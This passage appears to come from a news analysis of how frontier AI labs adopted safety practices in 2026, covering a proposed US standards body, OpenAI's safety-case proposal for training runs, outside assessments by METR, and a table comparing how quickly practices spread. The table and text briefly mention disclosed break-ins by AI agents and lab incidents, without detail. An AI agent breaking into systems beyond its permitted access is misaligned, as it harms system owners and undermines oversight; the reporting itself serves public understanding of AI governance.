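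Rivals agreed more readily on proposals. Semafor reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, and for labs to coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were among those who praised the idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. The US government was less receptive. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

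OpenAI also began to change how it decides whether training should continue. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aircraft.

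Anthropic's risk reports, which it introduced seven months earlier, serve part of the same purpose as a safety case. But they come out every few months and describe the risks of models that already exist, while a company would have to use a safety case to persuade someone before training went ahead. In November OpenAI also began to let METR and three other outside groups assess its safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR, which helped start the safety policies in 2023, had already agreed to review Anthropic's summer incidents, so it is now working with both companies.

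### How fast each practice spread

Some safety practices spread at least as quickly as reasoning models had, but rivals copied them less completely:

| Practice | First public example | Time until others followed | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | OpenAI, September 2024 | 2–5 months | DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic released working versions |
| Written safety policies | Anthropic, September 2023 | 3 months for OpenAI, 8 for Google DeepMind, about 17 for Meta | 12 of the 20 companies that made the Seoul promise |
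| Conditional promises to pause | Anthropic, September 2023 | 3–8 months | Four leading companies had weakened or dropped theirs by July 2026 |
| Disclosing break-ins by AI agents | OpenAI, July 2026 | 9 days for Anthropic, about 2 weeks for Meta | Several leading labs |
| Announced training pauses | OpenAI, August 2026 | 13 days for Anthropic | Partial and temporary at both companies |

Rivals were quickest to copy the disclosure of incidents, which was the least risky practice for them to adopt. A company that admits to an incident just after a competitor has done so attracts less blame than it would have alone, and it may look worse later if it stays silent. Companies have an incentive not to copy the promise to pause, because a company that keeps it falls behind unless its rivals pause too. Copying a reasoning model, by contrast, gives a company a better product whatever its rivals do.

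Safety practices are also much harder for outsiders to check than capabilities. Anyone can try a rival's new model and see whether it reasons, but customers can't see whether a company has really paused a training run. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of companies deciding case by case. At the end of November OpenAI asked all frontier labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become, and to prove their safeguards before passing each one. It didn't propose where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.
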